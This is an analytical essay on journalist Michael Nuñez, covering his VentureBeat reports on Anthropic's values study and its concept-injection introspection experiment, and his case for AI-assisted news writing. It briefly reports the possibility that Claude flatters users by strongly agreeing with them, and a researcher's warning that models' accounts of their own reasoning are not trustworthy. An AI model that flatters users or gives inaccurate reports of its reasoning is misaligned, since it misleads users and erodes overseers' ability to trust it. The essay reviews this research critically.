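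Nuñez described the study's limits near the end of his article. Deciding what counts as a value is subjective, Claude might have favored its own principles when it did the labeling, and the method needs real conversations, so developers can't use it before releasing a model. Anthropic's web summary, *Values in the wild*, lists the same three limits. The paper also warns that the study covered a short period and only one company's models, and it states that conversations alone cannot fully determine underlying values. Nuñez left out that last point, although it bears directly on the headline.

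Other parts of the article also follow the summary, which contains both the suggestion that Claude's rare refusals might reveal its "deepest, most immovable values" and the closing quotation that Nuñez credited to the paper. The article also includes two versions of a paragraph on Anthropic's funding, apparently through an editing slip. One gives Amazon a $14 billion stake, and the other says Amazon had invested $8 billion.

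Saffron Huang, the lead researcher, added in an interview with him that variants of the method could help catch problems before a wide release, and that her team was working on this. He also asked whether Claude was being too agreeable when it strongly supported users' values, as it did in 28.2 percent of conversations. Anthropic acknowledged in its summary that it could not separate appropriate agreement from flattery. Nobody from outside the company commented in the article.

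Other outlets cited the article, not always accurately. ITdaily, which quoted Huang's remarks to VentureBeat, reported that Claude had shown deviant behavior in 308,000 conversations. The mistake was ITdaily's own, because Nuñez had explained that this was the number left after filtering. But ITdaily's phrase "self-made moral code" resembled VentureBeat's headline. A technology blog also quoted the article in *Anthropic Discovers a Moral Code in Its Smart Software* (2025), and joked that a moral AI would reassure anyone a machine had found guilty.

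### "Hacked Claude's brain"

In October 2025 Nuñez reported on an experiment that tested whether a model can detect changes in its own internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the experiment in full. The version cited here is a January 2026 revision, so it may include details Nuñez did not have.

To find a pattern of activations that stood for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to Claude's activations during a different exchange and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if Claude coherently answered yes, identified the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. Without the last condition, Claude could have worked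 out the answer by reading its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when the injection was at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one, so lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation. To check whether the injections made Claude more inclined to say yes, Lindsey also injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that it normally answered no. The rate of yes answers did not rise.

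The VentureBeat article was headlined "Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain", followed by the claim that it noticed. The full article gave a fair idea of how fragile the ability was. Nuñez gave the 20 percent figure in the fifth paragraph and repeated it in a subheading. He reported that weak injections often went undetected, that strong ones produced what the researchers called "brain damage", and that some model variants raised false alarms. He also quoted Lindsey's advice to businesses: "Right now, you should not trust models when they tell you about their reasoning." Near the end, Lindsey said that for every result he knew of some "boring linear algebra mechanism" that could explain it.

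The opening is less careful. Nuñez wrote that researchers injected the concept of betrayal and asked Claude whether it noticed anything unusual, and that it "paused" before reporting an intrusive thought. The researchers had told Claude beforehand that they could inject thoughts and would do so on half the trials, according to the instructions printed in Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*. When Lindsey left out this explanation and asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection. Nuñez's article never mentions the explanation, which makes the result seem more spontaneous than it was.

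Nuñez also wrote of a "clear trend" for introspection to improve with general intelligence. The two most capable models did perform best overall, but Lindsey calls the trends across models complex, and he found no strong link between capability and performance on the main test among the other models. The article's conclusion that models already have "genuine introspective awareness, at least in rudimentary form" is also stronger than the paper's, which leaves open the possibility that the mechanisms are shallow and narrow. The passage about Claude planning its rhymes is misplaced, because that finding came from the March research, which Nuñez had covered himself.

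Some of the overstatement comes from the vocabulary of brains and thoughts, which Anthropic's researchers also use and which is hard to avoid. The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude's unspoken thoughts* covered a 2026 tool for reading concepts that Claude is using but has not put into words. It also used the phrase "private thoughts", but stated in the same sentence that Claude is not a person.

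Again, everyone Nuñez quoted worked for Anthropic. Outside experts were not hard to find, since Lindsey thanks the philosopher David Chalmers and several others for comments on drafts. Lindsey also discusses a study by Song and colleagues, who looked at whether models have special knowledge of themselves and found that a model predicts its own answers no better than its similarity to itself would suggest. One of those researchers could have told VentureBeat's readers whether Lindsey's experiment had overcome that objection.

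### Speed and reliance on the companies

The March and April articles appeared on the day Anthropic released the research, and the October one came out within days. Prompt coverage like this helps managers who are choosing an AI system and will never read a long technical paper. Lindsey's warning, for instance, matters to any company that planned to check a model's decisions by asking the model to explain them.

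Publishing that fast probably requires early access to the paper and its authors, and it leaves little time to call anyone else. The company then decides when the story appears and who explains it. In the April article, the company's summary also seems to have determined which weaknesses readers heard about. Nothing suggests that advertising or events influenced the coverage, and a tight deadline is enough to explain the lack of outside comment.

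Marshall's October 2026 advertisement for his next reporter, which was not a criticism of Nuñez, asked for work samples that showed original reporting "rather than write-ups of announcements", and for someone who would test vendors' claims. Measured against that standard, the Anthropic articles contain original interviews and many caveats, but no independent test of the findings. They are also only three articles about one company, and Nuñez did not always take a lab's side. In the same month as the first of them, he reported that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, had challenged the vision of AI's future held by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

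## His case for writing news with AI, and the objections

Soon after joining VentureBeat, Nuñez began publicly advocating AI-assisted writing, in which a language model supplies ideas, wording, summaries or edits and a person remains responsible for the text. He made his case first at a panel discussion, then in a letter to his staff, and later in two long podcast interviews. He was more careful in the letter than he was when speaking.

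### The Press Club panel and the Bloomberg article

On April 25, 2023, the San Francisco Press Club held a discussion at Microsoft's campus in Mountain View, California. Rachel Metz of Bloomberg moderated, and the eight panelists included a Microsoft vice president and reporters from Reuters, Agence France-Presse (AFP), *Wired* and the *San Francisco Examiner*. In the club's announcement of the event, *AI + Journalism = ?* (2023), Nuñez called AI a catalyst for journalism and "not a threat".

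Cartwright gives the fullest independent account in *How will AI change news in the future?*, written for a local newspaper, the *Daily Post*. Nuñez told the audience that he used AI every day to write headlines, come up with story ideas and edit his stream-of-consciousness drafts. He said it could do two hours of research in two seconds, although someone still had to edit and check the result.

The sharpest disagreement was about whether to tell readers that AI had helped produce an article. Benjamin Pimentel of the *Examiner* wanted a disclaimer on anything AI had generated, because he thought the trouble starts when people don't know they are dealing with a machine. Nuñez compared using AI to using Photoshop on an image and said of VentureBeat's audience, "I don't think our readers care, to be honest," but offered no evidence for this. Julie Jammot of AFP said her agency would not touch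 AI "with a six-foot pole", so that people could trust that a real person had written its stories. Yet she had conceded in the event announcement that news organizations would eventually adopt it.

Metz then wrote in Bloomberg that Nuñez's answer had surprised her. According to the extract that Talking Biz News reprinted, VentureBeat was using Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to help edit and write articles. It did not label stories containing "sentences and fragments" from a chatbot if they were truthful and independently verified. Nuñez expected the argument over such fragments to last six months. "I guarantee, in two years, it's not going to matter," he told her.

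He later called the article a "takedown" that made him look almost like an anti-labor technologist. The passages Talking Biz News reprinted are milder than that and mostly quote him.

Nuñez has also admitted to playing up his role. In his first interview with Big Valley Marketing, he recalled hearing the other panelists worry backstage about hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. He decided to be the pro-AI speaker and talked in "very hyperbolic terms", hoping that someone would tweet a quote. That is a reason to discount his boldest claims, but he repeated at least one of them offstage. He told the audience that generative AI would "touch every piece of the process of news" by the end of 2023, in the version published by PRSA, the trade body for American public relations. A week later he put much the same forecast in writing to his staff.

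Futurism, a technology news site, raised the most practical objections. CNET, Bankrate and *Men's Journal* had also promised to check AI-assisted articles and had published bad ones anyway. Chatbots often gave no sources or invented them, they might plagiarize, and nobody had a tool that could reliably detect their text. So Futurism considered it good practice to tell readers where information came from, whether a person or a chatbot had supplied it.

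Nuñez's position depended on the same promise of careful checking as CNET's, though CNET had used AI to draft whole articles and he was talking about fragments. Under his approach, readers also had no way to judge whether the promise was kept, because they would not know which stories needed the extra care.

The San Francisco Press Club unanimously elected Nuñez to its board that October, despite the controversy. In the club's announcement, *VentureBeat's Editorial Director Michael Nunez joins SFPC Board of Directors* (2023), its president, Curtis Sparrer, praised him for saying exactly how he used AI and said journalism needed provocative thinkers. Sparrer also runs Bospar, the public relations firm that had sponsored the panel, so he had reason to be pleased with the attention.

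### The letter to VentureBeat's staff

Roush (2023) published the full text of Nuñez's letter on May 2 in *How VentureBeat plans to use AI in its content*. VentureBeat also ran the letter on its own site, according to the San Francisco Press Club's *Letter from the editor*, so it was a public defense as well as an internal policy. Nuñez called the Bloomberg article "sensationalized" and said the panel had started a heated debate in his newsroom.

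He wanted reporters and editors to treat AI as a creative partner. They could use ChatGPT or Bing Chat to get past writer's block, look for new angles, and brainstorm headlines and ledes, the opening lines of news stories. He ruled out blindly copying and pasting what a chatbot produced, and staff would not "let AI write entire stories". Human copy editors would review, edit and fact-check every story, whether or not it used AI.

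Nuñez hoped to use the time saved for more interviews and deeper analysis. By the end of the year, he wanted to use AI from the first pitch to publication and produce "more, better stories at scale". But a newsroom can easily use the saved hours to publish more stories without improving them, and he did not explain how VentureBeat would prevent that. He also did not mention disclosure, which had caused most of the trouble.

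Some of his supporting arguments are weak. He wrote that if AI could help doctors it could surely help journalists, but that depends on whether it is accurate enough for each job. He also pointed out that the Associated Press had been generating stories with AI for nearly a decade, but the agency had mostly used software that put company earnings figures into templates. Such software can repeat a wrong number from its data, but it does not make up sources.

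Nuñez's best argument was that people have failings too. He conceded that AI systems were "narrow, biased and inconsistent", but argued that human beings were as well, and that they also get tired and fall into groupthink. An editor does much the same work when checking a chatbot's suggestion against the facts as when checking a tired reporter's. The difference is that the editor can ask the reporter who said something and when, and usually get an honest answer.

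Two years later, one of his reporters, VentureBeat senior AI reporter Emilia David, was among the journalists who described how they worked with AI in CJR's *How We're Using AI* (2025). She had just given ChatGPT a research paper and asked for a summary, three possible headlines and answers to questions that would have taken her an hour to look up. She tested story ideas on a chatbot she had set up to respond like a VentureBeat reader, organized her files for long features with Google's NotebookLM, and made stock illustrations with an image generator.

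This is close to what Nuñez had hoped for, except that David refused to let AI write for her, "no matter how formulaic some of the news I write may be". She thought even readers of routine earnings and sports stories deserved to hear the news from a person who understood why it mattered. Her account suggests that AI spread through much of VentureBeat's work, and that the newsroom let reporters keep it out of their writing.

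### Routine work and original reporting

In the first podcast, from around September 2024, Nuñez went further than he had in the letter, calling it a fool's errand to try to get by without AI. He was especially annoyed that reporters from Reuters and Bloomberg had been so skeptical on the panel, because he considered wire-service stories the most formulaic in the business. He argued that if anyone should resist AI, it was a writer like himself with a strong personal voice.

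He compared the skeptics to people who once thought a computer could never beat the best chess or Go players. But a chess program gets a definite result at the end of every game, and a finished news story contains no such result that a language model could use to check whether a quotation is real.

Nuñez also argued that blogs had beaten newspapers and weekly magazines by being faster, but that AI would make everyone fast. Reporters would then have to compete on sources, good questions and quotes nobody else had. He expected this to hurt reporters who never left their desks and built entire stories out of tweets.

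He repeated the argument in the second interview, Big Valley Marketing's *Third Anniversary Episode*, recorded in 2025 with the journalist Fred Vogelstein also a guest. He said AI would replace only the tasks that people had mistaken for journalism, such as transcribing interviews, reading 100-page reports and rewriting press releases. It could not win the trust of a source risking a career to expose wrongdoing. By then he thought the debate about whether AI belonged in journalism was over.

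Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at *Fortune* who produces many of his stories with AI, offers some support for this. In *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism's AI anxieties*, an interview by Oxford University's Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, he said the work had pushed him into more original reporting, because AI can only look backward and readers want something new. But his interviewers mentioned that in their survey of British journalists, those who used AI more often were also more likely to think they spent too much time on low-level tasks. AI may create new chores, such as checking its output, or people who already have too many chores may be quicker to try it.

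Nuñez, who had once wanted to write features for *Esquire*, was gloomier about long-form journalism. It "feels dead to me already", he said in 2024, blaming TikTok, Twitter and the difficulty of finding one's place again in a long web article. He made exceptions for books, deep investigations and a few well-funded magazines such as *The New Yorker*. In the letter, he had promised that AI would free reporters for more in-depth analysis, but if nobody wants to scroll through 3,000 words, as he now claimed, most of that analysis will have to be short.

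### Jobs and newcomers

Nuñez believes AI can be a "pro-labor technology". He called it a great equalizer for Mexican Americans like himself and for others trying to get into journalism, because those who learned to use it early would have an edge. He had seen early bloggers gain a similar edge when he was starting out.

Beginners have usually learned the trade by doing the routine work Nuñez wants to hand over to AI. In 2025 he said that writing obituaries early in his career had made him a better journalist, though he thought it was probably all right if students no longer did this. But he also said that people should arrive at VentureBeat with good instincts for a headline and a lede, which AI could then improve. A newcomer who uses AI to get into the profession may have no obvious way of acquiring the instincts that an editor with 15 years' experience already has.

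He was also less reassuring about jobs in general than "pro-labor" suggests. In 2025 he said that AI would not replace great journalists, but that journalists who used it would replace those who didn't. At the 2023 panel, he had described a "tsunami" that would "wash away a large chunk of the U.S. economy", according to Bospar's *Leading journalists share their views of and experiences with AI* (2023).

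Critics think publishers will use AI to cut staff no matter what individual reporters do. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology site 404 Media, told CJR that executives were laying off writers in the fantasy that AI would make the remaining ones more productive. In the same collection, the technology writer Brian Merchant pointed to his former paper, the *Los Angeles Times*, which had added an AI feature after laying off more than a hundred people.

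That order of events does not show that AI caused the layoffs, and the paper had been struggling for years. But a struggling publisher may well use AI to cut costs instead of paying for more reporting. Nuñez could speak for his intentions at VentureBeat, but employers elsewhere decide whether their reporters get the extra time.

### Can a model write the whole story?

In the 2024 interview, Nuñez also said, while discussing the opportunities AI offered, that a journalist could give a model an interview and have it "spit out a story". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 letter, in which he ruled out letting AI write entire stories.

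He was describing what journalists in general could do, and nothing shows that VentureBeat worked this way. One could also argue, as Nuñez came to believe, that the reporter who found the source and asked the questions has done the real journalism. But in that case the rule against AI writing whole stories restricts little. An editor who fixes a few sentences in a machine's draft has not copied it blindly, but the angle, order and quotes still come from the machine.

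Nuñez had earlier told Metz that he was not trying to turn press releases into articles by feeding them through a chatbot, "although I can probably do that." In 2025 he returned to the more cautious position, saying that VentureBeat was not trying to automate the news and wanted good writers who used AI to work faster.

Nuñez suspected in 2024 that many reporters were already using AI without revealing it. A survey Bospar commissioned for the 2023 panel seems to support him, since 78 percent of the media professionals who responded had used AI to write at least one sentence in a story. But only 74 percent had tried generative AI for work at all, so the two figures cannot describe the same group of people. Sparrer's article does not give the number of respondents.

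If Nuñez was right about the secrecy, that counts against his claim that nobody minds, because reporters have little reason to hide something their readers and editors would accept.

### The two-year prediction

Nuñez's deadline passed in April 2025. His guarantee covered only sentences, clauses and "small fragments of ideas", and he was partly right about these. Merchant, who thinks journalists have a duty to reject AI, told CJR in May 2025 that using it to revise a lede or brainstorm headlines was defensible, though he worried that it would weaken people's skills. Rubina Fillion, of *The New York Times*'s AI team, wrote in the Reuters Institute's *How will AI reshape the news in 2026?* (2026) that AI helps with first drafts of summaries at the paper but never writes articles.

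Disclosure remained contentious. Khari Johnson, a technology reporter at the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, said he might one day use AI to phrase a paragraph better, but that readers deserve to know if a reporter uses a language model while writing. Pimentel took the same position on the 2023 panel.

The best evidence on readers comes from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a survey in six countries including the United States. *What the public wants*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, reports that 12 percent of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62 percent for news made entirely by humans. Comfort rose with human involvement. The Reuters Institute found that people were happier with AI in editing and translation than in writing, and that they expected it to make news cheaper and faster but less trustworthy. MediaPost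 reported that only 33 percent thought journalists always or often checked AI's output before publishing it.

These findings don't directly test what Nuñez said. The survey covered the general public, and VentureBeat's readers, who buy AI systems for their companies, may well be more relaxed. Readers may also dislike AI news in principle and never notice a clause taken from AI. But the public's low confidence in checking is a problem for him, because checking was his whole reason for not labeling the text.

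After *The Wall Street Journal* profiled Lichtenberg on March 26, 2026, other journalists reacted angrily, and some readers told him he was a robot. He said the subject of AI had strained close friendships even before the profile. His editor had told the *Journal* that most of his AI-assisted stories were at least 50 percent his own work. That is far more AI than Nuñez's fragments, so the dispute doesn't refute Nuñez's prediction as he worded it, but it does show that journalists were still arguing, now about larger uses of AI.

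A European scandal that month bears more directly on Nuñez's case. The publisher Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch, formerly editor in chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and head of Mediahuis's Irish business, after *NRC* found false quotations in his newsletter. They appeared in 15 of the 53 pieces he had written since becoming the company's fellow for journalism and society in October 2025, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026).

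In one piece, Vandermeersch attributed invented remarks to eight people. One of them described in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) how she searched in vain for any occasion when she might have said the words. Vandermeersch said he had summarized reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries, trusting them to be accurate. His former colleague Fintan O'Toole argued in *The Irish Times* that the search for "responsible" AI in newsrooms was really a search for ways to cut jobs.

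Nuñez calls summarizing reports drudgery. He recommends using AI to read long documents and find good quotes in a two-hour interview, and he treats writing and judgment as work that needs a person. Vandermeersch's errors arose at the reading stage. David's rule against AI prose would not have prevented them either, because a reporter can write every word personally and still rely on a false summary.

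Nuñez's rule that human editors must check every story could have caught the quotations, provided the editors checked them against the original reports. But that takes time, which reduces the savings. David Caswell, a consultant on AI in newsrooms, wrote at the start of 2026 that the savings from automating individual tasks had been "underwhelming". He expected more from automating whole workflows with AI agents, which would leave editors with more to check.

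### AI's wider risks

Nuñez opened the May 2023 letter with the news that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, had resigned from Google. Nuñez attributed the resignation to Hinton's concern that companies were not ensuring the ethical use of generative AI, then turned to whether journalists could use it ethically. Hinton's concerns were much broader. He had left to speak freely about the dangers of AI, including the possibility that machines would become more intelligent than people and escape human control.

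Nuñez has discussed misinformation more than any other danger. He said in 2025 that AI would lead to more of it, because anyone, including a hostile government, can now set up a fake news site cheaply. He also expected personalized feeds to narrow people's views of the world. He proposed more technology as the remedy, predicting that within a year or two somebody would launch a very successful AI news service that promised to be free from bias, though he acknowledged that every model has biases.

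Dave Reddy, the podcast's host, asked Nuñez whether the government needed to regulate in response to fake news. Nuñez called it a huge question, talked at length about misinformation and never took a position. He described himself as "a techno-optimist at heart" and said he hoped innovative people were working out how to use AI for good. Reddy put his next question, about robots taking over, to Vogelstein. Nuñez did not raise catastrophic risk in either podcast or in the letter, although he had reported for VentureBeat on AI researchers' warnings.
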